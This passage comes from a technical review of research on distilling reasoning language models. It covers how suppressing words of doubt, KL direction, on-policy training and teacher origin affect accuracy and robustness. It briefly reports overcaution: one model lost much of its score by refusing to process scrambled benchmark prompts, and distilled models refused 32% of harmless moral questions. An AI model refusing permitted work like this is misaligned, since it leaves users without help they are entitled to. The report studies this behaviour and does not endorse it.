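The chemistry data contains 2,400 questions but only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights. The test questions are a held-out tenth of the same collection. The programming benchmark uses the same 131 problems for training and testing, with additional checks at the end. A model that has practised one of six procedures many times can carry it out without reconsidering. AIME problems differ from the training problems and from each other, so a model is more likely to start badly and need to reconsider.

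To test this within mathematics, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. But on new problems from AIME 2024 and MATH-500, self-distillation did the most harm when the training set was smallest.

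This supports the coverage explanation, but only for mathematics. Chemistry differs from mathematics in many other ways, including how much reasoning a question needs. Training on five of the six chemistry types and testing on the sixth would show whether the chemistry models had a similar loss that their own test set couldn't reveal.

### Are words of doubt the cause or a symptom?

When a model stops writing words like "wait", that might cause its loss of accuracy, or it might be a symptom of losing some deeper ability to check its work. The teacher's training signal does discourage such words. Kim and colleagues found that the disagreement between student and teacher was 1.9 to 6.8 times as large on these words as on the average frequent token, and was largest on "Hmm".

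This can do harm because the teacher may also discourage warranted doubt. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, asked Qwen3 teachers whether partial answers were correct so far. Even with the solution in view, the teachers identified only 13.0% to 25.5% of the answers that contained an error. Seeing the solution still raised their success rate by 22.5 to 26 points when they had to continue from an error, so they could reach the right answer without recognising where the student had gone wrong.

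For a more direct test, Kim and colleagues changed GRPO, which gives each token an "advantage". The advantage is positive if the answer did better than the model's other attempts at the problem, and training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely. They capped the advantage at −0.5 for the ten words of doubt, so training discouraged these words even in correct answers. The 7B R1 student's answers became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than under self-distillation.

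That run involved no solution, so suppressing these words was enough to cause some loss. But the penalty also interferes with the reward for correct answers. A control run that penalised ten equally common neutral words would show how much of the loss came from that interference.

A companion study by an overlapping team, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, also removed expressions of doubt without showing the model a solution. It instructed each of five models to reason without expressing doubt, collected 800 correct answers and trained that model on them. The table converts the AIME 2024 results to problems solved out of 30.

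| Model | Before training | After training on doubt-free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 (13.3%) | 2 (6.7%) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 (16.7%) | 1 (3.3%) |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 (16.7%) | 3 (10.0%) |
| R1 student, 7B | 15 (50.0%) | 9 (30.0%) |
| R1 student, 32B | 24 (80.0%) | 13 (43.3%) |

The differences in the top three rows are only two to four problems, which could easily be chance. These models also corrected themselves in fewer than 1% of their answers to begin with, so training could remove little useful doubt from them. Only the 32B R1 student's loss of 11 problems is convincing on its own. As in the experiment with solution-guided answers, the training text may have been shorter as well as more confident.

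The companion study also changed the models' wording without retraining them. Blocking words of doubt lowered the accuracy of the 14B and 32B R1 students by around 10%, and the models sometimes expressed doubt in other words. Inserting a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" into failed answers by Qwen3 base models corrected around 15% of them, although the phrase didn't identify the mistake. Doubt can evidently help even when it is imprecise. Only about a quarter of the doubts that reasoning models raised without an obvious error came in answers that had gone wrong.

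He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, help to separate the effect of doubt from that of length. They trained students away from a teacher with extra information by favouring tokens to which the student gave a higher probability than the teacher did. When the teacher was given the full solution, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from about 14% to 39.6%. When the teacher was given only a final answer that matched the student's, the student's responses grew from 3,900 tokens to the limit of about 32,000, but its accuracy never exceeded 16.3%.

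Seeing the solution cut the teacher's probability of "wait" to roughly a third of its usual value. Seeing a matching answer cut it only to about 70% of its usual value and mainly made the teacher more likely to stop. Moving away from the solution-seeing teacher therefore restored much more reconsideration. Moving away from the other teacher mostly delayed the end of the response, so length alone doesn't explain the gains.

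Even so, the words of doubt themselves are probably only part of the cause. When Kim and colleagues asked the solution-seeing teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible, its answers contained 31.4 such words instead of 8.8, but students trained with this teacher still lost much of their accuracy. A teacher that knows the answer can write "maybe" without considering an alternative, and a student that copies it may learn to write the word without learning to do the checking that should follow.

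### Where reported gains in mathematics come from

Some studies report that self-distillation improves performance in mathematics, but the gains don't necessarily come from showing the teacher the solution. Qiu and Agarwal found their largest lasting gains when the teacher had thinking mode on and the student had it off. When they removed the solution from the teacher's prompt, students scored higher on average at all three model sizes after 100 training steps, by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points, though the smallest difference was within the margin of error. The students had learned from a model that reasoned at length, and the solution had either not helped or reduced the gains.

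A popular version of the method caps how much any single token can contribute to forward KL, which can move the student away from its teacher. Suppose the next token is "so" or "wait", the teacher gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the student gives them 60% and 40%. The contribution of "so" is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.36. If that exceeds the cap, the term becomes a constant and no longer pulls the student towards "so". He et al. show that the student's effective target for "so" is then 0.9 × 60% = 54%, which leaves 46% for "wait". Training therefore raises the student's probability of "wait" from 40% towards 46%, although the teacher's is only 10%.

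This happened in practice with a very low cap. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, while its answers more than doubled in length and its probabilities drifted further from the teacher's. Without the cap, students moved closer to the teacher and became less accurate. The gains are therefore compatible with the finding that copying a teacher that sees the solution does harm.

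### Extra information that is a general rule

Self-distillation has worked better when the teacher's extra information is the same for every example. ULab UIUC's *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* reports that it can train the effect of a system prompt into a model without loss of accuracy and that it teaches a conversational style faster than RL, but that it failed on mathematics in the same experiments.

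The student can't see the extra information, so it must use one set of probabilities to approximate every teacher it could be trained on. With reverse KL, the best approximation is the teachers' geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1. If every teacher is given the same system prompt, their probabilities are identical and the student can copy them exactly. Teachers that see different solutions have different probabilities, so the student can't match them all.

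The compromise may also explain why the student stops expressing doubt. In a made-up example, a teacher that has seen a solution starting with "8" gives "8", "3" and "wait" probabilities of 94%, 5% and 1%. A teacher that has seen a solution starting with "3" gives them 5%, 94% and 1%. The student's best compromise is about 49%, 49% and 2%, so it rarely writes "wait" even though it is evenly split between the two numbers.

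Real teachers seem to share this preference. He et al. compared teachers that saw the right solution with teachers that saw a solution to a different problem. When both noticeably changed a token's probability, they changed it in the same direction more than 91% of the time, and the words most often affected included "maybe", "however" and "wait". *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) similarly found that the loss came mostly from what teachers shown correct solutions had in common with teachers shown incorrect ones. *One Symptom, Three Levers* concludes that extra information helps only if the student can reconstruct it at test time. A student can store a fixed rule in its weights, but it has to work out the solution to each new problem.

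### Giving both sides the same information

Some self-distilled students write as though the solution were in their prompt. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) found that students referred to a "reference solution" they hadn't been given, and did so more often as training went on. *DAPD* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrote that it was stuck on an AIME problem, then that it recalled a likely answer, which was wrong.

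The proposed remedy, Dual-Anchored Policy Distillation (DAPD), adds comparisons in which both predictions are made with a complete answer in the prompt. Normally, the teacher predicts the student's answer with the reference solution in its prompt, and the student predicts it without the solution. In DAPD, the model also predicts the student's answer with that same answer in its prompt, and training moves these predictions towards the teacher's. Another loss term keeps the predictions made with an answer in the prompt close to those made without one. DAPD also applies the whole procedure to the reference solution, using the student's answer as the guide.

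Wu and colleagues trained separate 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models for mathematics, coding and instruction following. Across six benchmarks, the models averaged 54.46 before training, 55.34 after ordinary self-distillation and 57.34 after DAPD. They also tested the mathematics-only models in other areas.

| Qwen3-4B, trained on mathematics | Mathematics | Coding | Tool use | Following instructions |
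|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.20 | 52.11 | 61.38 | 29.67 |
| Ordinary self-distillation | 62.59 | 49.32 | 61.81 | 33.67 |
| DAPD | 65.28 | 54.14 | 61.79 | 33.00 |

Ordinary self-distillation raised the mathematics score slightly while lowering the coding score by almost 3 points. DAPD raised both.

The most direct test of the information gap replaced the ordinary loss with the comparison in which both sides see a complete answer. Mathematics accuracy, averaged over five model sizes, fell from 60.56% to 53.24% after 300 steps of ordinary self-distillation, and only to 59.46% with the replacement. Matching the information may have prevented most of the drop. But the replacement never directly trains the predictions the model makes without seeing an answer, so it may just have changed the model less.

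Invented recollections can't explain much of the drop in accuracy either. Over the 300 steps of ordinary self-distillation, they rose from 4 to 20 in 5,400 answers, while correct answers fell by about 395. Wu and colleagues don't report whether DAPD restores words of doubt, which might help explain how it works.

DAPD's advantage also depends on capping each token's contribution to the loss. Without the cap, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with DAPD scored 62.50 in mathematics, practically the same as ordinary self-distillation with its cap. All the main comparisons used a single training seed, so repeated runs are needed to show how reliable the 2-point average gain is.

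## DeepSeek-R1 students given altered prompts

The tests of R1 students described above changed how a model sampled its answer or what text interrupted it, but not the wording of the problem. Language models are generally sensitive to wording, and distillation could make a student more so. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect of this kind, using a platform of the same name that runs 46 tests of language models' safety, security and privacy. On prompts altered to mislead a model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.9 out of 100, while the R1 student with the same architecture scored 2.6.

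Deniz and colleagues conclude that off-policy distillation destroys robustness unless on-policy training follows it. If this were generally true, developers would have to distrust any model trained only on another model's text. But the score of 2.6 is so low that it probably reflects answers the scoring software couldn't read, and the proposed explanation also has problems.

### How the tests alter a sentence

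The adversarial prompts come from two collections, AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. Both use five tasks in which the model must pick a label, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, or whether two questions have the same meaning. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the platform, describes the alterations, which are supposed to leave the correct label unchanged. Some programs misspell important words or replace them with synonyms, others paraphrase the whole sentence, and people wrote some of the misleading examples by hand.

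A second test measures out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness, meaning performance on text unlike the training data. It uses film reviews rewritten in ten styles. The table shows part of one positive review and four of its rewritten versions.

| Style | Part of the review |
|---|---|
| Original | the film is a refreshingly serious look at young women |
| Typing errors | the film is a refreshinly serius look at yung women |
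| Shakespearean words | the film is a refreshingly serious behold at young distaff |
| Tweet, loosely paraphrased | this movie is a refreshing look at teenage girls |
| Shakespearean, loosely paraphrased | 'tis a soberly sad look on young women |

The last version arguably turns praise into a complaint, so not every rewrite keeps the original meaning, and a perfect score may be impossible. The best model on this test, Gemini 3, scored 91.6.

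### The scores of the R1 students

The table compares Llama-3.1-8B with the R1 student in all nine areas that aiXamine covers. Higher scores are better in every area. For over-refusal, a high score means the model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model break its rules.

| Area | Llama-3.1-8B | R1 student, 8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
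| OOD prompts | 79.4 | 10.0 | −69.4 |
| Adversarial prompts | 56.9 | 2.6 | −54.3 |
| Safety alignment | 96.6 | 73.4 | −23.2 |
| Hallucination | 62.0 | 45.8 | −16.2 |
| Jailbreaks | 55.4 | 43.9 | −11.5 |
| Code security | 70.0 | 60.5 | −9.5 |
| Fairness | 65.7 | 59.3 | −6.4 |
| Privacy | 78.6 | 73.5 | −5.1 |
| Over-refusal | 90.3 | 89.2 | −1.1 |

The 14B R1 student, which has the architecture of Qwen2.5-14B, also did badly, with 7.9 on adversarial prompts and 30.5 on OOD prompts.

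Deniz and colleagues compare these students with models that the company Deep Cogito made from the same two architectures by iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In IDA, a model uses extra computation to find better answers and is then trained to produce such answers directly. IDA moderately lowered the adversarial score for Llama-3.1-8B and raised it for Qwen2.5-14B. The R1 students' scores must therefore have a more specific cause than distillation.

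### Does training on teacher text collapse entropy?

Deniz and colleagues blame the off-policy objective, which for the R1 students is the SFT loss on R1's text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{teacher}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $p$ is the student. For any single answer $y$, the loss is lowest when $p(y\mid x)=1$. Training therefore pushes the student to put all its probability on the teacher's exact text, according to the argument, and its entropy falls towards zero. This steepens the boundary between one output and another until a small change in the prompt can flip the result. On-policy training would have prevented the collapse, but they say that it was missing because R1 and its students split text into different tokens.

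The argument looks at one answer at a time, whereas the loss is an average over all the answers the teacher might write. If $q$ is the teacher's distribution, the average for a given prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The student can't change the teacher's entropy $H(q)$, and the forward KL term is zero only when $p=q$, so the best possible student has the same entropy as the teacher. If the teacher calls an ambiguous review positive 70% of the time, a student that does the same has an average loss of 0.61, while one that calls it positive 99% of the time has an average loss of 1.39.

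Entropy can still collapse through memorisation. If the training data has only one answer per prompt, the student can memorise that answer and lower its loss by giving it a probability near 1, whatever probability the teacher gave it. This is a serious risk when a student makes many passes over a few hundred examples. It is less likely with DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, and memorising those wouldn't determine how the student treats a film review it has never seen. The looping students made the opposite error and spread their probability over several hard steps.

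A collapse in entropy also wouldn't lower these scores by itself, because aiXamine runs the models at temperature 0. Greedy decoding picks the most probable option, so sharpening a model's probabilities without changing their order produces the same labels as before. To lower the scores, distillation would have to change which option ranks first, and a collapse in entropy doesn't explain why that would happen.

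Deniz and colleagues' supporting evidence comes from the models' internal representations of 50 adversarially altered film reviews; they don't measure entropy. For each review, they took the last-layer vector at the final position of the prompt from both the distilled model and the original, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

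| Average similarity to the original model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 student | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| IDA model | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The R1 students' vectors are almost unrelated to the originals, but this could be because the models begin their responses differently. A model uses this vector to choose the first token of its response. An R1 student normally begins with reasoning, while an ordinary chat model asked for a one-word answer begins with that word. The vectors should therefore differ even if both models eventually give the same label. Repeating the comparison with the unaltered reviews would show whether the alterations contribute to the difference.

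Greater similarity to the original model doesn't mean greater robustness in the IDA models either. The Llama version stayed closer to its original and lost some robustness, while the Qwen version moved further away and gained some.

### Scores far below chance

The 8B student scored 2.6 on the adversarial tasks, where random guessing would score about 47 because four of the five tasks have two possible labels and the other has three. It scored 10.0 on the OOD reviews, where guessing would score 50.

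A badly confused model should score near chance. To get 10.0 by writing the wrong labels, the student would have to tell positive reviews from negative ones almost perfectly and then swap the labels, since reversing its answers would give a score of 90, close to Gemini 3's. Adversarial prompts can push a model somewhat below chance because they are designed to mislead, but the OOD rewritings were not designed to do so.

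It is much more likely that most responses contained no label that the scoring software could read. If the student matched Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy whenever its label was readable, it would score 2.6 on the adversarial prompts with readable labels in 5% of its responses, and 10.0 on the OOD prompts with readable labels in 13%.

The results by prompt set that Deniz and colleagues published in 2025 suggest the same thing. The 14B student scored 45% on one of the ten sets of adversarial prompts and zero on two others, whereas random guessing would score above zero on all ten. At the time, they attributed the student's poor result to its reasoning data rather than to entropy.

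### Unfinished answers and unread labels

Some responses may have lacked a readable label because they hit the token limit before the student reached its answer. aiXamine allowed 2,048 tokens per response, while the usual limit for R1 students is about 32,000. Running at temperature 0, below DeepSeek's recommended range, would make this more likely because it makes repetitive loops more common. But classifying a film review takes much less reasoning than solving a competition problem, so the limit seems unlikely to have cut off nine responses in ten.

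The other possibility is that the software failed to extract the right label from complete responses. The prompts require an exact label, such as "yes" or "no", or "positive" or "negative", which a program then extracts from the response. Neither paper explains how the program does this. An R1 student that reasons about a review may well mention both "positive" and "negative" before choosing. A program that looks for the label at the start, or rejects text containing both words, would mark a correct response as wrong.

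One R1 student, built on Qwen3-8B, did not collapse. It scored 65.6 on adversarial prompts and 86.4 on OOD prompts, nearly the same as R1 (67.2 and 86.2). Like the others, it was trained off-policy, in its case on reasoning from a later version of R1, so training only on teacher text can't be enough to cause a collapse.

This student also reasons at length, so the software can evidently read the output of some reasoning models. A change in the software might explain the difference. The 14B student has the same adversarial score in both papers, so its result probably dates from before the first paper appeared in April 2025. Qwen3 came out afterwards, and Deniz and colleagues may have tested the R1 student based on it with a newer version of the software.

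Even with perfect scoring, the study could not establish a robustness loss. It gives no scores on unaltered sentences, so readers can't tell how far any model's score fell when the wording changed. The OOD collection apparently includes the originals, since it has 9,592 sentences, eleven times the 872 reviews used to build it, but the published scores cover only the ten altered versions.

It is also unclear which version of Llama-3.1-8B they tested. Meta published a base model and an instruction-tuned version, and a score of 96.6 on safety alignment suggests they tested the tuned one. DeepSeek built its student from the base model. If the comparison used the tuned version, the student may never have had some of the abilities it appears to have lost.

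| Missing information | Result that would support a real loss | Result that would suggest another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses with a readable label | Nearly all are readable | Few are readable, so the student failed mainly at the answer format |
| Score on unaltered sentences | Close to Llama's score | Also near zero, so the altered wording made little difference |
| Score at the recommended temperature and token limit | Still near 2.6 | Much higher, so the rollout conditions caused the failure |
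| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | The base model, which shows how the student performed before distillation | The tuned model, so the gap includes the effect of Meta's tuning |

A student that can't produce a one-word label within 2,048 tokens is still a poor choice for someone who wants a cheap classifier. But that person would need to change the answer format or the token limit, and making the student more robust to reworded prompts wouldn't help.

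Measuring a model's answer probabilities directly avoids unreadable responses. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) measured these probabilities on families of related physics questions and classed each model as sensitive or stable on each family. The 32B R1 student was sensitive on 27.1% of the families, compared with 50.0% for a Qwen model. The student's average sensitivity score was 0.70, half the Qwen model's 1.40.

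If distillation had made the student overreact to small changes, these differences should have been in the opposite direction. However, the test measured the probabilities before the student had written any reasoning, and the student might be more sensitive by the time it normally answers.

### Competition problems in scrambled text

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of AIME problems much more drastically, using 13 reversible changes such as spelling every word backwards, alternating the letters of two problems, or writing the text in a zigzag across several lines. Where a change needed decoding, the prompt explained the rule, and the model had to recover the problem before solving it.

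The 70B R1 student scored 0% on some of these changes, including the alternating letters. Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA distilled from R1's reasoning, lost 53% of its accuracy on average, compared with 3% for GPT-5.4. Both students are fragile when the text looks strange, but so is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which is not an R1 student. It lost 47% and also scored 0% on the alternating letters. It isn't a clean control, because the Qwen team distilled the original Qwen3-30B-A3B from larger models. The benchmark also leaves out the models from which the students started, so its results can't show whether distillation made them more fragile.

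Large drops in score can also come from unfinished answers or refusals. Responses that reached the 32,000-token limit counted as wrong. When the problem's text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems, so many of its responses probably reached the limit. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts.

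In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues kept the wording of the problems unchanged but put several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Accuracy on the last problem fell in all five open models as the number of earlier problems grew, even with up to 128,000 tokens available. One of the five, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is not an R1 student either. Golikov and colleagues suspect that a model's own earlier reasoning distracts it. In the models they examined, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and later layers still went to the earlier problems while the model worked on the last one.

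### Changed instructions around the same question

The instructions around a question can also change. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested this with reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and instruction-tuned models from the same families. In the privacy test, the prompt contained personal details such as card numbers, along with three examples of an assistant either refusing to reveal them or revealing them. The table shows average results before and after each change.

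| Measure | Change of instructions | Instruction-tuned models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | Neutral, then told to avoid toxic text | 17.7% → 13.5% | 20.3% → 13.8% |
| Stereotyped answers | Neutral, then a general jailbreak | 4.9% → 1.8% | 10.5% → 8.8% |
| Accuracy on moral questions | Neutral, then told to ignore human values | 59.1% → 70.4% | 52.5% → 62.4% |
| Personal details leaked | Examples of refusing, then of revealing | 22.4% → 96.5% | 5.1% → 49.7% |

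The distilled models gave more stereotyped answers and did worse on moral questions under both sets of instructions. But changing the instructions affected the two groups about equally on the first three measures, with differences of roughly two points or less. On privacy, the misleading examples raised leaks by 45 points in the distilled models and 74 in the others, so the distilled models were more robust there.

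The distilled models refused less appropriately than the instruction-tuned models. They refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5%. They declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, compared with 25%, although declining is usually the right response to such questions. Scoring problems may affect these figures too. In another group of models, accuracy on moral questions was 25.7% and the refusal rate was 82.7%. These add up to more than 100%, so some correct answers must also have been counted as refusals, unless the two figures have different denominators.

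Kini and colleagues compare reasoning models made with SFT, RL and distillation, and find the largest and most consistent harm after SFT. However, their groups overlap. The SFT group includes s1.1, which is also a distilled model because its developers trained it on 1,000 reasoning traces from R1. The RL group includes DeepScaleR-1.5B, an R1 student with further RL. The supposedly matched comparison model for the 1.5B R1 student is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but the student was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The results describe how particular released models behave, but they can't separate the effects of the three methods.

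They suggest that harm comes from drift, which they measure as the KL divergence between the reasoning model's responses and those of the instruction-tuned model. The 1.5B models that drifted most tended to have the worst results. The link is weaker across types of prompt. The 1.5B R1 student's drift was 357 on neutral toxicity prompts and 27 on neutral moral questions, yet distilled models on average became only slightly more toxic, while their refusals of moral questions rose by 31 points. KL over a whole response also grows with its length, and reasoning models write long responses. A high value means the text has changed a lot, but doesn't show whether it got better or worse.

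### Students that rely on fewer components

Distillation might also make a model fragile by leaving it with fewer internal components to fall back on. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) studied this in smaller and mostly older models. The main teacher was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and its student was DistilGPT2, with 82 million parameters and half as many layers. Both models had to continue a sequence of numbers scattered through meaningless phrases such as "Van done in 1."

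The researchers disabled attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, one at a time. They measured how much disabling each head reduced the model's preference for the correct next number over the last number in the prompt.

| Role of the disabled head | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moving them to the end of the text | −42% | −73% |
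| Finding the next number | −35% | −78% |

The student had no counterpart to a fourth important head in the teacher. But distillation also removed a harmful component that pushed the teacher towards repeating the last number.

Haskins and Adams found the same tendency in two other pairs, one based on the language model BERT and one on Llama-3.1-8B. On average, disabling a component reduced the student's performance 4.0 times as much as the teacher's in the GPT-2 pair, 2.7 times as much in the BERT pair and 2.6 times as much in the Llama pair. In all three pairs, the student has half as many layers as its teacher. If each model spread the work evenly, halving the number of components would double the importance of each. The students seem to concentrate the work somewhat more than their size requires, although the estimates are rough.

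Similar performance didn't guarantee similar internal workings. The BERT student was closer to its teacher in performance than the GPT-2 student was, but its components matched its teacher's less well (0.89 against 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match).

Disabling a head differs from altering a prompt, and Haskins and Adams did not test whether unusual prompts disrupt the heads the student depends on. Their explanation also depends on the student having fewer parameters than its teacher. R1 students are much smaller than R1, but they have exactly as many components as the base models DeepSeek built them from. Disabling the same heads in an R1 student and its base model would therefore show whether imitation makes a model rely on fewer heads even when its size doesn't change.

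## Students trained on their own outputs

Deniz and colleagues proposed on-policy training as the way to make students robust, and the theory of compounding error behind DAgger supports this. But on-policy training usually also uses reverse KL, and often changes other settings, so most comparisons can't show how much training on the student's own outputs matters.

### Changing one setting at a time

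Piskorz and colleagues separately varied the source of the training answers, the direction of the KL divergence, and the learning rate. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical questions, science questions, and three-number Countdown puzzles. The higher learning rate was five times the lower one, and they trained three students for each combination of settings.

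The best on-policy setting averaged 72% across the tasks, and the best off-policy setting averaged 73%. The direction of the divergence mattered more than which model wrote the answers. Forward KL averaged 71% to 73% at both learning rates with either model's answers, while reverse KL averaged 35% to 72%.

The students were also tested on seven benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, including tests of general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Across all the runs, the average score on these benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. On-policy students lost about as much as off-policy students. A developer who compared the forward-KL students only by their average on the target tasks could easily choose one whose average on the unrelated benchmarks had fallen by more than 11 points.

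These benchmarks change the task itself, so the drop is not quite a robustness loss in the sense used here. It is still unusually clean evidence about causes, because the students started from the same weights and trained on the same prompts for the same number of updates.

The medical task shows how the three settings interact.

| Training on medical questions | Lower learning rate | Higher learning rate |
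|---|---|---|
| On-policy, forward KL | 67.0% | 55.7% |
| Off-policy, forward KL | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| On-policy, reverse KL | 69.3% | 59.3% |
| Off-policy, reverse KL | 5.7% | 46.0% |

The higher rate also lowered the forward-KL students' accuracy on this task, though the drop isn't visible in the average over three tasks. The 5.7% figure varied a lot between runs, but Piskorz and colleagues offer an explanation for why reverse KL does so badly on the teacher's answers.

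Training adjusts the raw score that the student gives each possible next token $v$. The derivatives of the two losses with respect to that score are

$$\text{forward: } \pi_S(v)-\pi_T(v), \qquad \text{reverse: } \pi_S(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}-D\right],$$

where $D$ is the reverse KL at that prefix. Suppose the teacher opens a Countdown answer with "8" or "3" equally often, while the student opens with "3" only 0.1% of the time. For "3", the forward derivative is −0.499 and the reverse derivative about −0.007, so reverse KL pushes the student towards "3" about seventy times more weakly. Since reverse KL mainly penalises what the student itself favours, it depends more on seeing the prefixes that the student produces.

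Some of on-policy training's good reputation may come from this pairing. Student-written answers rescue reverse KL from a weakness that forward KL doesn't have.

### Where on-policy data helped

On-policy data did help when the puzzles got harder. Piskorz and colleagues tested the Countdown students on puzzles with four numbers instead of three, without further training, and the on-policy students scored 10% to 15% higher than the off-policy students under both KL directions. But this advantage did not reliably last through later RL. After 300 steps of RL on four-number puzzles, off-policy students that had started near zero had the highest scores. Some of the reverse-KL students improved quickly and then collapsed.

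The teachers' answers in these tasks averaged 94 to 135 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to compound. In a follow-up on mathematics, where answers averaged 622 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL did best on MATH-500. Piskorz and colleagues ran each setting in the follow-up only once and call the advantage suggestive.

Two studies of other tasks favour on-policy training more clearly. *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (2026) trained small models to rank search results, and the on-policy student did significantly better than an off-policy one on unfamiliar ranking tasks. Replacing the teacher's graded scores with yes-or-no labels gave the best validation score among the main variants but a much lower score on the unfamiliar tasks. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), students learned from a teacher with safety built into its pretraining. On-policy students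 kept more of the teacher's resistance to harmful prompts than off-policy students, which sometimes resisted less well than a baseline with ordinary safety training.

Piskorz and colleagues checked how sampling temperature affects students' accuracy. Students trained on-policy with forward KL averaged 37% on the science questions at temperature 0.5. When the researchers resampled one of these students on 20 prompts, its accuracy held up to temperature 0.7 but dropped sharply at 1, where its entropy exceeded 7 nats per token. That is more uncertainty than choosing among 1,100 equally likely tokens, approximately. The R1 students instead failed at low temperatures.

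The training loss did not reveal the problem because forward KL is close to zero whenever the student's and teacher's distributions match, even if both are almost random. Early in training, the student's text became so incoherent that the teacher's next-token predictions were nearly uniform too. Piskorz and colleagues report no off-policy student at the same range of temperatures, so their results don't establish that the student-written answers caused the sensitivity to temperature.

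### Teachers that began as the same model

How far the effects of on-policy training extend beyond the training prompts seems to depend on where the teacher came from. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) call a teacher same-origin if it and the student descend from the same trained model, and cross-origin if they don't. For the 1.5B R1 student, JustRL-1.5B is a same-origin teacher because its developers trained that student with RL on mathematics to produce it. Polaris-7B is cross-origin because it descends from the 7B R1 student.

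In their most informative runs, Li and colleagues used no mathematics prompts. They trained the 1.5B R1 student on science questions and instruction-following prompts, with feedback from one of two same-origin teachers, then tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. The student had averaged 8.8% on those sets before training.

| Same-origin teacher | Teacher's own average | Student trained on mathematics prompts | Student trained on science and instruction prompts |
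|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B | 19.3% | 19.3% | 17.5% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 16.7% | 15.8% | 14.9% |

Without seeing a mathematics prompt, the student closed 83% of the gap to JustRL and 77% of the gap to Nemotron. With JustRL as its teacher, its score on Chinese problems rose from 11.2% to 21.1%, and its score on a test that chains AIME problems together rose from 6.0% to 12.3%. (The two entries of 19.3% need some caution. The teacher and the student have identical scores on all five tests, so one row of results is probably a copy of the other, and the 83% may be slightly off.)

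A student can also pick up its teacher's weaknesses, even in subjects the training prompts don't cover. JustRL is worse at science than the student it was teaching, and training with it lowered the student's score on GPQA Diamond, whether the prompts were about mathematics or science. A developer who used JustRL to improve the student's mathematics and tested only mathematics would have seen a clear improvement and missed the decline in science.

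Cross-origin teachers had a narrower effect. Light-R1-14B has a higher mathematics average than Polaris-7B, but it was a worse teacher for the 7B R1 student, the model from which Polaris-7B was trained. The student taught by Light-R1-14B reached 49.7% on AIME 2026 and hardly improved on chained problems. Polaris-7B itself scores 62.5% on AIME 2026, and its student came close to its level across the mathematics tests.

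A student with a same-origin teacher improved about equally at programming whether it trained on programming or mathematics prompts. With a cross-origin teacher, training on programming prompts worked much better. In another cross-origin pair, where Qwen3-32B taught an 8-billion-parameter model, training on English mathematics also improved results on Chinese and chained problems, but programming scores barely changed.

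To look for a cause, Li and colleagues compared the 16 tokens that the student and teacher each ranked most likely at each step. During training, the overlap rose markedly for same-origin pairs and stayed flat or fell for cross-origin ones. They conclude that a same-origin student moves towards the teacher's whole policy, while a cross-origin student fits it mainly on the kind of prompt used in training. This agrees with the Countdown experiments of Zhang, Gai and colleagues, where imitation worked best when the student could represent the teacher. But the cross-origin teachers in the two main comparisons were larger than the same-origin ones, so size may account for part of the difference.

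If a cross-origin student improves only on familiar prompts, its benchmark gain overstates its general improvement, even if it hasn't lost any ability. This matters to a developer who expects the new score to carry over to unfamiliar prompts.

### Geometry solutions that never finish

On-policy distillation can also undo something the student has already learned. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, studied this with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 2-billion-parameter student, both Qwen3-VL models, which read images as well as text. The models had 1,536 tokens to solve each problem from Geometry3K, all of which came with diagrams. The teacher finished only 78% of its solutions within that limit.

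The SFT students learned only from the teacher's correct solutions. The table compares them with on-policy students. Results are averages over four runs, with 900 problems for training and 500 others for testing. An unfinished solution counts as wrong.

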